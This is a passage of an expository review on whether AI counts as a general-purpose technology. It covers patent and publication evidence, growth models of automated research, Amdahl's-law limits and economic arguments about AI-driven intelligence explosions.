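Their example of a narrow technology is the purpose-built robot that works in a cage in a car factory and repeats a precisely programmed movement. They consider such robots closer to advanced machine tools than to AI. They allow that more responsive robots may become general-purpose, but they see little sign that robotics changes how researchers work, apart from exceptions such as space probes. Their table has no place for a robot that learns to see and grasp through deep learning, because they treat robotics and deep learning as separate technologies.

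Cockburn and colleagues also worry that, although the basic algorithms are public, the data that make them useful in a particular field may belong to one company. If every company keeps its data to itself, people in each field learn less, and less knowledge gets back to the people who improve deep learning.

### What the papers and patents showed

To check these ideas, Cockburn and colleagues collected AI publications from 1955 to 2015 and American patents from 1990 to 2014. They sorted the documents into three fields using keywords and, for patents, also the patent office's own classes. Symbolic systems reason with rules and symbols written by people. Robotics covers machines that respond to their surroundings. Learning covers neural networks and similar programs that adjust themselves to data.

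| Field | Publications | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | 58,853 (61%) | 3,832 (28%) |
| Robotics | 20,655 (22%) | 5,524 (41%) |
| Symbolic systems | 11,938 (12%) | 3,930 (29%) |
| General AI | 4,394 (5%) | 329 (2%) |
| Total | 95,840 | 13,615 |

The main finding is that the number of AI papers stagnated in computer science journals but rose steeply in journals of other fields. By the end of 2015, nearly two-thirds of new AI papers appeared outside computer science. Papers on learning accounted for most of the change. From 2009, the number published in applied fields more than doubled in seven years, reaching just under half of all AI publications, with large gains in medicine, radiology and economics. Researchers outside the United States led the rise.

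The timing fits the account that neural networks suddenly began to work well, and it is good evidence that scientists in many fields wanted to use them. It is much weaker evidence that they discovered more as a result, because a radiology paper that uses a neural network counts the same whether the network saved years of work or none. Cockburn and colleagues called their findings preliminary and thought it too early to look for knowledge flowing between learning research and the fields that used it.

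In the patents, by contrast, robotics still led at the end of the period, and 71 per cent of all the AI patents fell under computer hardware and software. However, in *AI as a new emerging technological paradigm*, Damioli, Van Roy and colleagues (2024) examined patents from 2000 to 2016 and found AI inventors spreading into service industries outside computing. Cockburn and colleagues dropped papers that combined their three fields, so they could not detect learning methods moving into robots.

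### How research becomes growth

A count of papers cannot show how much faster an economy would grow if AI did research. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, approach that question with a model, which starts from an equation for new ideas:

dA/dt = R × A^φ

A is the stock of ideas, which determines how much each worker can produce, and R is research effort. The exponent φ describes how past ideas affect the search for new ones. If φ is positive, earlier discoveries make later ones easier. If it is negative, researchers have used up the easy discoveries and the next ones take more work.

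Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of ideas, R/A^(1−φ). As long as φ is below 1, the denominator rises as ideas accumulate, so research effort must keep rising to hold growth steady. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) takes φ to be −2, based on earlier research. At that value, effort has to grow by 3 per cent for ideas to grow by 1 per cent a year.

AI enters through R. Aghion and colleagues divide research into many tasks, such as reading, programming and running experiments, and let machines take over some of them. They combine the outputs of the tasks, X, as follows:

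R = (∫ Xᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ), with ρ below zero

This is a kind of average in which the smallest values count most. If ρ = −1 and two equally important tasks each have an output of 1, R is also 1. If one task's output then becomes infinite, R rises only to 2. Aghion and colleagues sensibly keep ρ negative, because if it were positive, research could do without people altogether, and merely buying more machines would have led to explosive growth before AI.

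#### A temporary rise

Suppose machines take over half of all research tasks and are so plentiful that those tasks no longer cause delays. The researchers move to the other half, so each remaining task gets twice as many people. With ρ = −1, effective research effort rises fourfold, because half the delays are gone and the remaining tasks go twice as fast.

Growth then speeds up temporarily. Once the change is complete, research effort again grows only as fast as the number of researchers. With φ = −2, the stock of ideas ends up about 59 per cent larger than it would have been, but its growth rate returns to its original level. A single round of automation, however large, permanently raises the growth rate only in the special case where φ = 1.

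#### A lasting rise

For growth to stay higher, machines have to keep taking over tasks. Aghion and colleagues study the case in which they take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. Researchers then concentrate on ever fewer tasks, and the growth rate of ideas settles at

g_A = (g_C + g_S)/(1 − φ)

where g_S is the growth rate of the number of researchers and g_C is the growth in their effectiveness as their work narrows. For example, let φ be 0, ρ be −1 and the number of researchers grow by 1 per cent a year. Without automation, ideas also grow by 1 per cent. If machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year, g_C is 2 per cent and ideas grow by 3 per cent. The formula assumes that machines stay plentiful enough for people to remain the scarce input.

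#### An explosion

If machines do all the research, the machines themselves, K, replace research effort in the first equation:

dA/dt = K × A^φ

Better ideas raise output, which pays for more machines, which find more ideas. When φ is above zero, this loop makes income infinite within a finite time. That can't happen in a real economy, so the result is best read as meaning that growth would keep accelerating until something outside the model stopped it.

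With ρ below zero, an explosion of this kind requires machines to do every task. Aghion and colleagues also consider a more forgiving case, in which plentiful machines can partly make up for scarce people. Let β be the share of research tasks that machines do, and α their share of the tasks in producing goods and services. If ideas raise output in proportion, growth explodes when

β > (1 − α)(1 − φ)

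With all three values at one half, the condition holds, since 0.5 is more than 0.25, even though people still do half of all the work. But with φ at −2, even fully automated research is not enough unless machines also do more than two-thirds of the work in the rest of the economy. The harder ideas are to find, the more this argument depends on automation outside research.

An explosion can also start slowly. In the simplest version of the equation, where AI improves itself and nothing else changes, growth that starts at 3 per cent a year becomes infinite after about 67 years if φ = 0.5, and after more than 300 years if φ = 0.1.

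### The work AI leaves undone

The tasks left to humans limit how much AI can speed up a project. If a project takes 100 days and AI does 80 days' worth of the work 100 times faster, that part takes 0.8 days. The other 20 days are unchanged, so the project takes 20.8 days, which is about 4.8 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so it could be at most 5 times faster.

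The table extends the illustration to other shares and speeds.

| Share of the work AI does | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | AI instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | No limit |

Computer scientists call this rule Amdahl's law. If AI does 80 per cent of the work, making it ten times faster again would add almost nothing to the overall speed, while extending it to 95 per cent of the work would more than triple that speed.

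The illustration leaves out what a laboratory does with the people it no longer needs for the other 80 per cent. If they could share the remaining work equally, it would take 4 days instead of 20, and the project would run about 21 times faster. That might happen if the remaining work is checking code, but not if it is waiting to see whether patients in a drug trial recover.

Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) models a fixed research budget that moves to wherever it does the most good. In the main example, machines already do half of research tasks and account for a third of spending. If infinitely capable AI takes over a quarter of the human tasks, progress becomes at most 4 times faster. If it takes over 90 per cent, progress becomes at most 225 times faster. Both limits depend on the assumption that every other research machine, from microscopes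 to particle accelerators, also becomes infinitely productive.

To gauge how tightly research tasks depend on one another, Jones cites estimates from hundreds of scientific and technical fields that put ρ near −1 in the typical field. Those estimates come from differences among people, so they may not apply to machines. As an everyday check, Jones notes that a computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced nearly that fast.

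Some limits would remain even if AI did every task. Computers have become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, but the laws of thermodynamics leave power plants little room to improve. And if the easy discoveries are gone, AI would face the same scarcity that people do. Aghion and colleagues compare research to fishing, where AI may help the fishermen, "but it would not change what is in the pond". New researchers also have to learn more and more before they can contribute, but they think AI might escape this limit because a machine may be able to absorb far more of what is already known.

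Very fast invention could even discourage inventors. Aghion and colleagues describe a case in which machines do the first step of each innovation and people do the second. If a successor replaces each new product almost immediately, people earn too little from the second step to make it worth doing, and innovation slows.

### AI that improves AI

The case for faster invention looks strongest in AI research, because AI is both the tool and the product. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop in which AI systems get better at AI research and so add to the effective research workforce, which then builds still better systems. AI companies already report that AI speeds up their research. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gives a more than 60 per cent chance that AI research will be done with no human involvement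 by the end of 2028.

A feedback loop can operate without accelerating. Engineers have long designed new chips with software that runs on the previous ones, and this has not led to runaway progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore distinguishes ordinary feedback from self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in human labour or computing power from outside.

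In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the research organisation Forethought proposes a test that compares how fast AI software improves with how fast research effort has had to grow to keep it improving. If doubling research effort makes the software more than twice as efficient, the same chips can run more than twice as many AI researchers, and each round of improvement comes faster than the last. If doubling the effort makes it less than twice as efficient, each round adds less and the process fades.

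This test is closely related to the growth model's equation for new ideas, in which the ratio of the growth of ideas to the growth of effort is 1/(1 − φ). The ratio is above 1 exactly when φ is above zero. Jones and Tonetti's value of −2 for φ implies a ratio of one-third for the economy as a whole. Forethought finds that the ratio for AI software is probably above 1, in which case fully automated AI research could produce dramatically better systems within months on a fixed stock of chips. The argument for an explosion therefore depends on research effort having unusually high returns in AI software.

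AI may matter most as a way of inventing. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, points out that nearly every stage of software research, including testing, happens inside a computer. An AI can propose, test and revise a change thousands of times, whereas a new drug or chip needs physical tests.

Forethought's estimate has a weakness, however, because it measures research effort by the number of human researchers, while AI researchers also need computing power for experiments. If bigger experiments drove some of the past progress, extra AI researchers sharing the same chips will achieve less than we would predict from the ratio.

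Counting researchers also hides differences in ability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that the standard model implies enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. It distinguishes efficiency, the amount of research AI produces from a given amount of computing on the tasks it can do, from capability, the share of tasks it can do at all. Gains in efficiency act like growth in the number of AI researchers, but unless capability also rises, people still have to do the hardest tasks.

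### What AI research still needs from other industries

The strongest current version of the argument covers the whole economy. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model a network of research sectors with two feedback loops. Progress in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In their simulation, based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and just 5 per cent of tasks in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years.

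This result means that much less application work has to come first. On the embedding view, growth depends on how fast industries redesign themselves, one after another. In the simulation, a small amount of automation elsewhere is enough to connect those industries to rapid progress in software. AI companies also avoid much of the co-invention problem at the start because they are their own first customers, as Google and Amazon were with earlier AI.

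Other industries still matter more to the argument than the 5 per cent figure suggests. Software accounts for about 2 per cent of American GDP. Jones and Tonetti calculate that making all the tasks software now does infinitely productive, with everything else unchanged, would raise GDP by only about 2 per cent, or less if tasks depend on one another more tightly. Doing the same for cognitive work worth a third of GDP would raise GDP by less than a fifth in their main case. These calculations leave out any inventions that better software might lead to elsewhere, and the gains in the simulation have to come from those inventions.

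Davidson and colleagues reply that their result holds despite bottlenecks if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. Much of the disagreement is therefore about speed. In one of Jones and Tonetti's scenarios, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. This scenario also leads to an explosion, but only around 2060, when machines take over the last human tasks. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, likewise expects large gains only after AI has removed the vast majority of such bottlenecks.

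AI research also depends on other industries for its inputs. In *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, Forethought estimates the chance that each of three feedback loops could sustain acceleration by itself. The estimate is about 50 per cent for better software on existing chips, 65 per cent for better chip technology, and 80 per cent for producing more chips. The two loops with the higher estimates run through physical laboratories and factories, so AI would have to be useful to chip engineers and in chip plants. Once AI companies need more money for chips than investors will provide, the rest has to come from customers, and a bank or a hospital will keep paying only if it has found a use for AI that is worth the price.

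## The case that AI is not a separate general-purpose technology

The arguments so far rest on the assumptions that AI is a single technology, that it is new, and that "general-purpose technology" is a useful category. Economists and historians have challenged all three. Some see AI as a large system of many technologies, some see it as the latest stage of computing, and some doubt that the category explains much. The dispute is partly about names, but the rival descriptions also lead to different expectations about what will delay AI and which firms will lead.

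### A system of chips, data and software

Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?*, argue that AI is more like a railway or a telephone network than a single invention such as the dynamo. They think it is premature to call AI a general-purpose technology and expect the label to turn out wrong. An AI application needs algorithms, computing power, data and a defined problem. Chip makers, data owners and software firms supply these under different rules and at different speeds.

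They compare AI with a general-purpose technology on the three standard criteria and two others.

| Feature | General-purpose technology | AI, according to Vannuccini and Prytkova |
|---|---|---|
| Pervasiveness | Most industries use it heavily | Many industries use it, few of them heavily |
| Technological dynamism | The core technology improves quickly | Shared, but progress comes in bursts and needs chips, data and algorithms to advance together |
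| Innovational complementarity | One core technology and its users encourage each other to invent | Shared, but several core industries deal with many users, and AI also takes part in inventing |
| Uniqueness | It has no close substitute | People or older software can usually do the same job |
| Delay before wide use | Users need time to adapt | Producers need time to obtain data, hardware and skills |

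So AI shares technological dynamism and innovational complementarity with general-purpose technologies, though in an altered form. It lacks their pervasiveness and uniqueness, and its delays have a different cause.

On pervasiveness, they borrow a distinction between having many uses and being widely used from Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey's *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*. A technology can have some use in every industry but be little used in most of them. In the United States in 2019, AI jobs made up 2.4 per cent of job advertisements in the information sector and 0.1 per cent in construction. In a Census Bureau survey covering 2017, only 2.8 per cent of firms were using or testing machine learning. Prytkova's earlier work, which mapped the links between digital technologies and industries, found that AI gained links with more industries than any other digital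 technology between 1977–1990 and 2005–2020, but that its links were the weakest on average.

These figures are now poor evidence about AI's reach because they all predate the spread of generative AI, which dramatically widened AI's potential scope, according to *Generative AI at the Crossroads*. Counts of advertisements for AI specialists also miss everyone who uses AI in another job, just as a count of programmers would miss most people who use a computer. Narrow use early on also proves little about whether a technology is general-purpose. Kishtainy (2025), in the IMF article *A New Industrial Revolution?*, suggests that AI may be a distinct general-purpose technology on the scale of steam, and points out that steam-powered sectors were at first only a small part of the economy.

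The uniqueness test has a similar weakness. Vannuccini and Prytkova observe that a firm could go back to analysing its business or screening job applicants without AI, and the whole system would not collapse. In 1900 a factory owner could have gone back to steam. Electricity became indispensable after people had built factories, homes and other inventions around it. Bekar and colleagues, who proposed the uniqueness test, expect general-purpose technologies to start out crude and narrow. In their view the electronic computer was clearly a general-purpose technology by 1990 but not in 1950, with no exact date for the change.

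Vannuccini and Prytkova also think that AI's role in inventing makes it closer to a method of invention than to a general-purpose technology, but that, like computing, it could be both.

#### Why the links between components matter

Their account of complementarity is more useful, because it changes what we should expect. The 1995 model has a single core technology, so every user benefits when another's demand improves it. Vannuccini and Prytkova point out that different industries want different improvements. Makers of self-driving cars need very accurate algorithms, because mistakes have serious consequences, and chips that do not drain the battery. Drug companies and hospitals want algorithms that can explain their results, and they need medical records that privacy rules may stop them from getting. A chip that saves a car's battery may do nothing for a hospital that cannot get those records,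 so one industry's demand may benefit another less than the model implies.

Vannuccini and Prytkova take their alternative, the large technical system, from the historian Thomas Hughes and others who studied infrastructure. Hughes used the term "reverse salient" for a component that has fallen behind the rest and holds back the whole system. System builders are the people or organisations that fit the components together and settle the standards, which for AI are mainly the large technology companies. As a system grows, it gains momentum and its design becomes harder to change, so Vannuccini and Prytkova want governments to pay attention while the design is still unsettled.

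A modified version of the earlier numerical example clarifies the problem of the lagging component. In the original, one core producer and two application sectors, acting separately, reached a quality z of about 0.29 and a total surplus of 0.47. In the modified version, a chip maker and a software firm replace the core producer and share its costs and income equally, and z is the quality of the worse component. The two firms can still reach 0.29, but they can also get stuck at any lower level, because neither gains by improving its component alone. If both stop at 0.1, for example, total surplus is only about 0.19. A firm that makes both components avoids this problem, which may be one reason why large AI companies design their own chips.

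If producers cause most of the delay, AI will spread as fast as they can obtain data and chips, and a hospital's billing rules will matter less than Bresnahan thinks. Vannuccini and Prytkova mentioned ready-trained models as one way around the shortage of data, but thought that only some companies could use them. Such models are now on general sale, so a firm can buy one instead of collecting enough data to train its own, although it still has to connect the model to its records and change its procedures. Users therefore account for a larger share of the delay than they did in 2021, while producers are still limited by the supply of chips.

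AI could be both a large technical system and a general-purpose technology. Electricity supply is one of Vannuccini and Prytkova's own examples of a large technical system, and electricity is also a standard example of a general-purpose technology. They might answer that the dynamo was the general-purpose technology and the grid was the system, but the same distinction could be drawn between the neural network and the data centres, chips and data around it. Bekar and colleagues include dependence on a supporting cluster of other technologies in their definition of a general-purpose technology, and they allow a closely related group of technologies to count as one. Whether to call AI "large" or "pervasive" is therefore mostly a question of vocabulary, but it is a factual question whether chips, data or hospital procedures are holding it back.

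### The latest stage of computing

A second group of critics accepts that AI may transform the economy but denies that it breaks with earlier technology. They work in evolutionary economics, which describes technical change in terms of paradigms, or shared ways of solving problems built on a cluster of related technologies. Engineers spend decades making improvements within a paradigm, following a path that the economist Giovanni Dosi called a trajectory. The current paradigm grew out of microelectronics, software and telecommunications in the second half of the twentieth century. These critics place AI on that paradigm's trajectory, as software that has improved thanks to faster chips and more data.

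Santarelli, Staccioli and Vivarelli (2022), in *Automation and Related Technologies*, examined 5.9 million American patent applications published from 2002 to 2019. They first took the applications that patent examiners had placed in a technical class for robotics or AI. They then searched the full text of the others for the word "robot" or for any of nearly fifty terms associated with AI, such as "neural network" and "speech recognition". In total they found 208,351 robotics patents and 585,376 AI patents, including 51,691 in both groups.

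Not all of these are equally about robots or AI, so Santarelli and colleagues arranged them in four layers.

| Layer | Patents it contains | Robotics | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, the core | The half of the classified patents with the largest share of relevant classes | 11,409 | 138,626 |
| 2 | The next quarter of the classified patents, and the quarter of the text matches that use the search terms most | 47,628 | 145,555 |
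| 3 | The last quarter of the classified patents, and the next quarter of the text matches | 35,488 | 134,403 |
| 4, the periphery | The remaining half of the text matches | 113,826 | 166,792 |

Santarelli and colleagues linked about 83 per cent of the patents to companies and compared the companies' industries. Makers of computers and electronics had the largest share in both fields, with 22 per cent of robotics patents and 26 per cent of AI patents. The leaders in the core of each field were machinery makers in robotics, with 30 per cent, and professional and technical services, which include software development, in AI, with 23 per cent. They conclude that the new knowledge depends closely on the computing paradigm and looks more like a deepening of it than a revolution.

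Santarelli, Staccioli and Vivarelli treat robotics and AI as one body of knowledge, which they call automation, and not as two general-purpose technologies, because patents in the two fields are concentrated in similar industries. They describe automation's pervasiveness as considerable but "not impressively widespread". In each field, twelve of the 99 industries in the classification held more than 80 per cent of the patents, and ten of the twelve were the same for both. *Robots, AI, and Related Technologies* (2021), the first version of the study, measured how similar the two fields' distributions across industries were. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the similarity rose from around 0.65 in the core to about 0.93 in the periphery.

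The link with computing is real, but the study probably overstates it. Its search terms for AI include "internet of things", "big data" and "holographic display", which would bring in a good deal of ordinary computing. The search terms cannot explain the result in the core, which contains only patents that examiners had classified. A larger problem is that the study does not compare AI patents with other patents. Computer makers apply for many patents of all kinds, so we would need to know whether their share is unusually high in AI. Robotics and AI also look similar partly because a quarter of the robotics patents are in the AI group as well and are counted in both, but that overlap is also a sign that the fields are converging.

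A more basic limit of the study as evidence about pervasiveness is that it shows which industries own inventions, not which industries use them. A bank that buys fraud detection from a software company may use AI constantly without holding any patents. Electricity would look just as narrow on this measure if a few electrical firms held all the patents, even if every factory in the country used it.

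#### Signs of a new paradigm

Vivarelli also took part in a study that comes close to the opposite conclusion. Damioli, Van Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Is artificial intelligence leading to a new technological paradigm?*, the published version of their 2024 working paper, asked whether AI invention shows the signs that accompanied new paradigms in the past. In such periods, invention spreads beyond the old industries, leading firms lose their places, newcomers multiply, and the new technology leads to further inventions. They looked for these signs among 23,915 companies, universities and other applicants around the world that had at least one AI patent family between 2000 and 2016. (A patent family is all the filings that protect one invention.)

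Damioli and colleagues found all four. The core computing and electronics industries produced around 50 per cent of AI patent families in the early 2000s and about 35 per cent by the mid-2010s. The share from service industries outside computing rose from about 12 per cent to 36 per cent, with large gains in education, research and trade. The fifty most active applicants accounted for about half of each year's AI inventions at the start but less than 30 per cent by the end. By the mid-2010s almost 70 per cent of each year's AI applicants were patenting in the field for the first time, up from just over 55 per cent ten years earlier. The average age of these newcomers fell from 19 years to 12.

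Their evidence for the fourth sign comes from 10,624 applicants whose first AI patent dated from 2003 to 2013. These applicants filed an average of 24.4 patent families outside AI in the three years before that patent and 43.6 in the three years after, a rise of 79 per cent. Non-AI patenting in the full sample rose by an average of only 5.9 per cent over three years.

This comparison does not show that AI caused the increase. A firm that is expanding its research is likely to file more patents of every kind, including its first in AI. Damioli and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a proper comparison group. About 80 per cent of the extra patents came from the 10 per cent of applicants that had already patented the most. They suggest this may mean that a firm needs experience to benefit from AI, but it would also happen if large research departments were just growing.

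The evidence on newcomers is better, but it can't settle the argument alone, because many young firms enter any field that grows quickly, including fields such as smartphone apps that nobody considers a break with computing. In their published abstract, Damioli and colleagues cautiously say that AI may bring a new paradigm "or, at least, a major radical transformation within the ICT paradigm" (ICT stands for information and communication technologies). Defenders of the continuation view could accept the second possibility.

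The two patent studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Santarelli and colleagues mainly describe levels, such as the large share of AI patents that computing firms hold, while Damioli and colleagues describe changes, including the decline in that share. Their sources also differ, since one study uses only American patents and the other underrepresents American applicants.

AI could depend completely on computing and still be a separate technology. Computers need electricity, but few people describe the computer as a late stage of electrification. Damioli and colleagues note that AI also has a different basic function. Computers made arithmetic easier and the internet made it easier to manage information, whereas AI makes predictions. But computers make these predictions by doing arithmetic, and there is no agreed rule for when a new function amounts to a new technology.

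In the 1995 model, it makes little difference whether AI is a new core technology or a large improvement in an existing one, because either raises the quality of the core. The distinction does matter for predicting who will benefit. If AI extends computing, established digital firms should keep their lead, and other firms will adopt AI faster because they already have useful records and software. A new paradigm would favour young firms and require more institutional change, and schools, laws and management practices would take longer to adapt. By the mid-2010s young firms had begun to enter AI invention, as would be expected if AI were a new paradigm, but patenting in a field is easier than taking customers from an established firm such as Google.

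### Doubts about the concept

The economic historian Alexander Field has criticised the whole idea of a general-purpose technology. Bekar and colleagues, who defend it, treat Field's 2011 objections as representative of what historians say. Field distinguishes an invention's versatility from its economic importance. The cotton gin did only one thing but may have raised productivity a great deal, while the felt-tip pen has many uses but was only a slight improvement on earlier pens. Field judges importance by total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it, and by social saving, which is roughly the extra cost to society of using the next best method.

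By this reasoning, a long list of industries using AI is not enough to show that it is a general-purpose technology. We would also need to know how much better AI is than the software or people it replaces, and that might be very different for an online shop's recommendations than for drug research.

Bekar and colleagues reply that the pen does not meet their definition because it has many close substitutes. They admit that the boundary is a matter of degree, but so is the boundary between an industry with a few competitors and one with many, which economists find useful. This reply works better for the pen than for the cotton gin. Bekar and colleagues also accept that narrow technologies can have some of the same effects, so the label does not reliably identify the inventions that matter most for growth. Some researchers have also applied the label very freely. Vannuccini and Prytkova list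 studies that use it for carbon nanotubes, 3D printing and a technique for recombining DNA.

#### Electricity's poor score

Moser and Nicholas (2004), in *Was electricity a general purpose technology?*, rejected the hypothesis that electricity was a general-purpose technology, though it should be one if the category means anything. They used later citations of patents that publicly traded companies had obtained in the 1920s to test whether electrical inventions had the broad influence that the theory predicts.

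Either electricity was not a general-purpose technology or the measure fails to capture what made it important, and there are good reasons to think the measure is at fault. A patent cites earlier inventions that resemble it, so a patent for an electric washing machine may cite other washing machines but not the motor. The sample also starts about four decades after the first power stations, when many of the inventions that let other industries use electricity were already old. American patents had no printed citations until 1947, so citation records for patents from the 1920s mostly omit the first two decades of influence. The sample is also limited to publicly traded companies, which leaves out individual inventors and small firms, many of which were in the industries that used electricity.

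The evidence on use is very different. Jovanovic and Rousseau, in *General Purpose Technologies* (2005), found that the American economy adopted electricity more broadly than information technology. Santarelli and colleagues cite two studies by Sergio Petralia that also support electricity's claim to be a general-purpose technology. One measures how well a technology enables others by how often its patent classes appear alongside many different classes in the same patents. The other finds that electrical and electronic technologies strongly raised growth in American counties in the 1920s, thanks to adopters who could develop and complement them.

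If we rejected every measure that gave an unwelcome answer, no test could count against calling AI a general-purpose technology. It is fairer to try a measure on familiar cases before using it on AI. A measure that ranks electricity low is not measuring breadth of use, so a high score for AI on it would also be weak evidence that AI is a general-purpose technology.

The productivity record is a stronger objection to the concept of a general-purpose technology. In *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?*, Ristuccia and Solomou (2014) compared the use of electricity in manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan. They found no general boost to productivity as electric power spread in the early twentieth century. The gains varied widely between countries and industries, and they concluded that general-purpose technologies are of limited use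 for predicting growth.

Bekar and colleagues answer that we should define general-purpose technologies by their technical characteristics, not by their effect on the whole economy. They say a slowdown followed by a surge was inevitable only in the early models. This saves the concept but gives up the prediction that drew many people to it. Someone who accepts their definition can call AI a general-purpose technology without expecting any particular rise in growth.

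This last dispute bears on how AI spreads. All five countries had access to electric power but got very different results from it, and Petralia's findings suggest this was partly because adopters differed in what they could build around it. That supports the embedding view, although the evidence comes from electricity, which could not help its users adapt. Field's argument about the pen and the cotton gin, by contrast, is mainly about which technologies count as general-purpose, and AI would spread at the same rate if economists dropped the term.

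## How AI measures on breadth, improvement and follow-on invention

Economists can measure how broadly useful AI is, how fast it improves and how much further invention it leads to, even if they disagree about what to call it. They have mostly used patents, because patent offices sort inventions into technical fields and patents cite earlier related inventions. These records go back decades and cover many industries. But people can use AI heavily without inventing anything they could patent.

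### The generality index

The usual measure of breadth is the generality index. To calculate it, a researcher finds the later patents that cite an invention and works out what share of the citations comes from each technical field. The index is one minus the sum of the squared shares:

G = 1 − (s₁² + s₂² + … + s_N²)

If all the citations come from one field, G is 0. If they come equally from four fields, each share is 0.25, the squares add up to 0.25, and G is 0.75. If one field supplies 70 per cent and three others supply 10 per cent each, the squares add up to 0.52 and G is 0.48. Squaring gives larger shares extra weight, so a technology that one field dominates scores low even when inventors in other fields also cite it.

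The formula 1/(1 − G) gives the number of equally important fields that would produce a score of G. A score of 0.75 corresponds to four fields and 0.48 to about 1.9. In the second example, four fields cite the technology, but it is about as general as one that two fields cite equally.

The highest possible score with N fields is 1 − 1/N, so this limit depends on how finely the patent office divides technology. The classification shared by American and European patent offices has nine broad sections, which limits G to 0.89. Using its 674 narrow classes instead raises the limit above 0.99. Scores are comparable only between studies that divide technology in the same way.

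Researchers often leave out citations from an invention's own field, which can change the result a great deal. Suppose a computing patent receives 100 citations, 92 from computing and two from each of four other fields. G is about 0.15 with all citations included and 0.75 without those from computing. The second figure measures how evenly the other fields cite the patent, but doesn't reflect that they supply only eight of the 100 citations.

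The index is also harder to interpret when researchers calculate it for a whole group of patents. If each of four patents has citations from only one field, and the field is different for each, every patent scores 0 but the group scores 0.75. A high score for AI patents as a group could therefore mean either that AI is a general technology or that the group is a collection of narrow ones.

### Four ways of finding AI patents

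Researchers must decide which patents count as AI before they can measure its breadth. *Measuring artificial intelligence* (Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways of doing this, using US patents granted from 1990 to 2019.

The keyword method searches patent text for terms that Cockburn and colleagues used, such as "machine learning" and "neural network". The science method selects patents that cite at least one scientific paper on AI. A third method, from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents and related rights, combines search terms with technical classes. The United States Patent and Trademark Office instead trained a machine-learning program to recognise eight components of AI, including speech, vision and hardware.

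| Method | AI patents, 1990–2019 | Growth, 2010–2019 | Generality index, broad sections | Average number of narrow classes per patent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 54,145 | 377% | 0.81 | 1.92 |
| Science citations | 178,004 | 91% | 0.77 | 1.97 |
| WIPO | 158,652 | 302% | 0.76 | 2.05 |
| US patent office | 595,047 | 107% | 0.73 | 1.64 |

Together the four sets contain about 732,000 patents, of which only 10,062, or 1.37 per cent, are in all four. The overlap is small partly because the keyword set is small. Even if the other methods had found every patent in that set, the four-way overlap could not have exceeded about 7 per cent. In fact, fewer than a fifth of the keyword patents are in all three of the other sets. When Hötte and colleagues compared the sets two at a time, the patents in both sets made up at most about 20 per cent of the patents in either.

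The methods also give different estimates of how common AI is, from about 3 per cent of the American patents granted in 2019 with the narrowest method to about 17 per cent with the broadest.

All four sets have some features of a general-purpose technology, but to different degrees. The keyword set scores highest on generality, equivalent to 5.3 equally important fields. The patent office's set is eleven times as large but scores lowest, at 3.7. The gap is statistically significant.

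The contents of the sets probably explain part of the difference. The keywords include terms for robots, and 31 per cent of the keyword patents fall in the section for industrial operations and transport, compared with 4 per cent of the patent office's. In the science set, 16 per cent are in chemistry, because universities and drug companies cite a lot of research. WIPO's method is designed to select patents from the section that contains computing, so 95 per cent of its patents are there. How broad AI looks therefore depends partly on whether we count a robot or a method of drug discovery as AI or as something that uses AI.

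#### Claims that rest on one definition

The keyword set shows AI patenting speeding up dramatically, with the annual number rising almost fivefold between 2010 and 2019. In the patent office's set, the number only about doubled, after growing much faster in the 1990s. Both descriptions of the patent system are correct. The first version of the study, *Exploring Artificial Intelligence as a General Purpose Technology with Patent Data* (2022), notes that the British government adopted a national AI strategy in 2021 expecting rapid progress, although AI invention had begun to slow around 2010 by the American patent office's definition. It also warns that anyone who wanted AI to look strongly general-purpose could get that result by choosing keywords.

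Another problem with keywords is that vocabulary changes. Hötte and colleagues used terms that became popular from the mid-2000s, so some of the growth may come from inventors describing familiar work in newer language. Something similar appears in patents on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. WIPO's *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026) finds weak growth in patents on "autoregressive models" and suggests that applicants now call the same systems "large language models".

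A claim about "AI patents" that uses one definition is therefore best read as applying only to the patents that fit that definition. This includes claims in the studies by Santarelli and colleagues and by Damioli and colleagues, which used different searches to find AI patents. Under all four definitions, however, AI patenting grew, a growing number of patents outside AI cited AI patents, and AI patents drew citations from more fields than the average American patent did.

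On the generality index for whole groups, all four AI sets score below American patents in general. This comparison puts AI at a disadvantage, because the group of all patents mixes every technology and so attracts citations from every field. Counting the fields that cite each individual patent avoids this problem, and AI scores above average on that measure. However, so do patents on genetic engineering and on technologies for dealing with climate change, so a high score does not set AI apart. The climate category is also broad by design, since patent offices created it to collect inventions from many fields.

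The exact scores are less dependable than the ranking. Between the 2022 and 2025 versions of the study, the broad generality scores of the science, WIPO and patent office sets each rose by 0.04 or 0.05, although the number of patents in each set stayed the same. The order of the four methods did not change. In other studies, a difference of a few hundredths between AI and another technology could easily come from the method of calculation.

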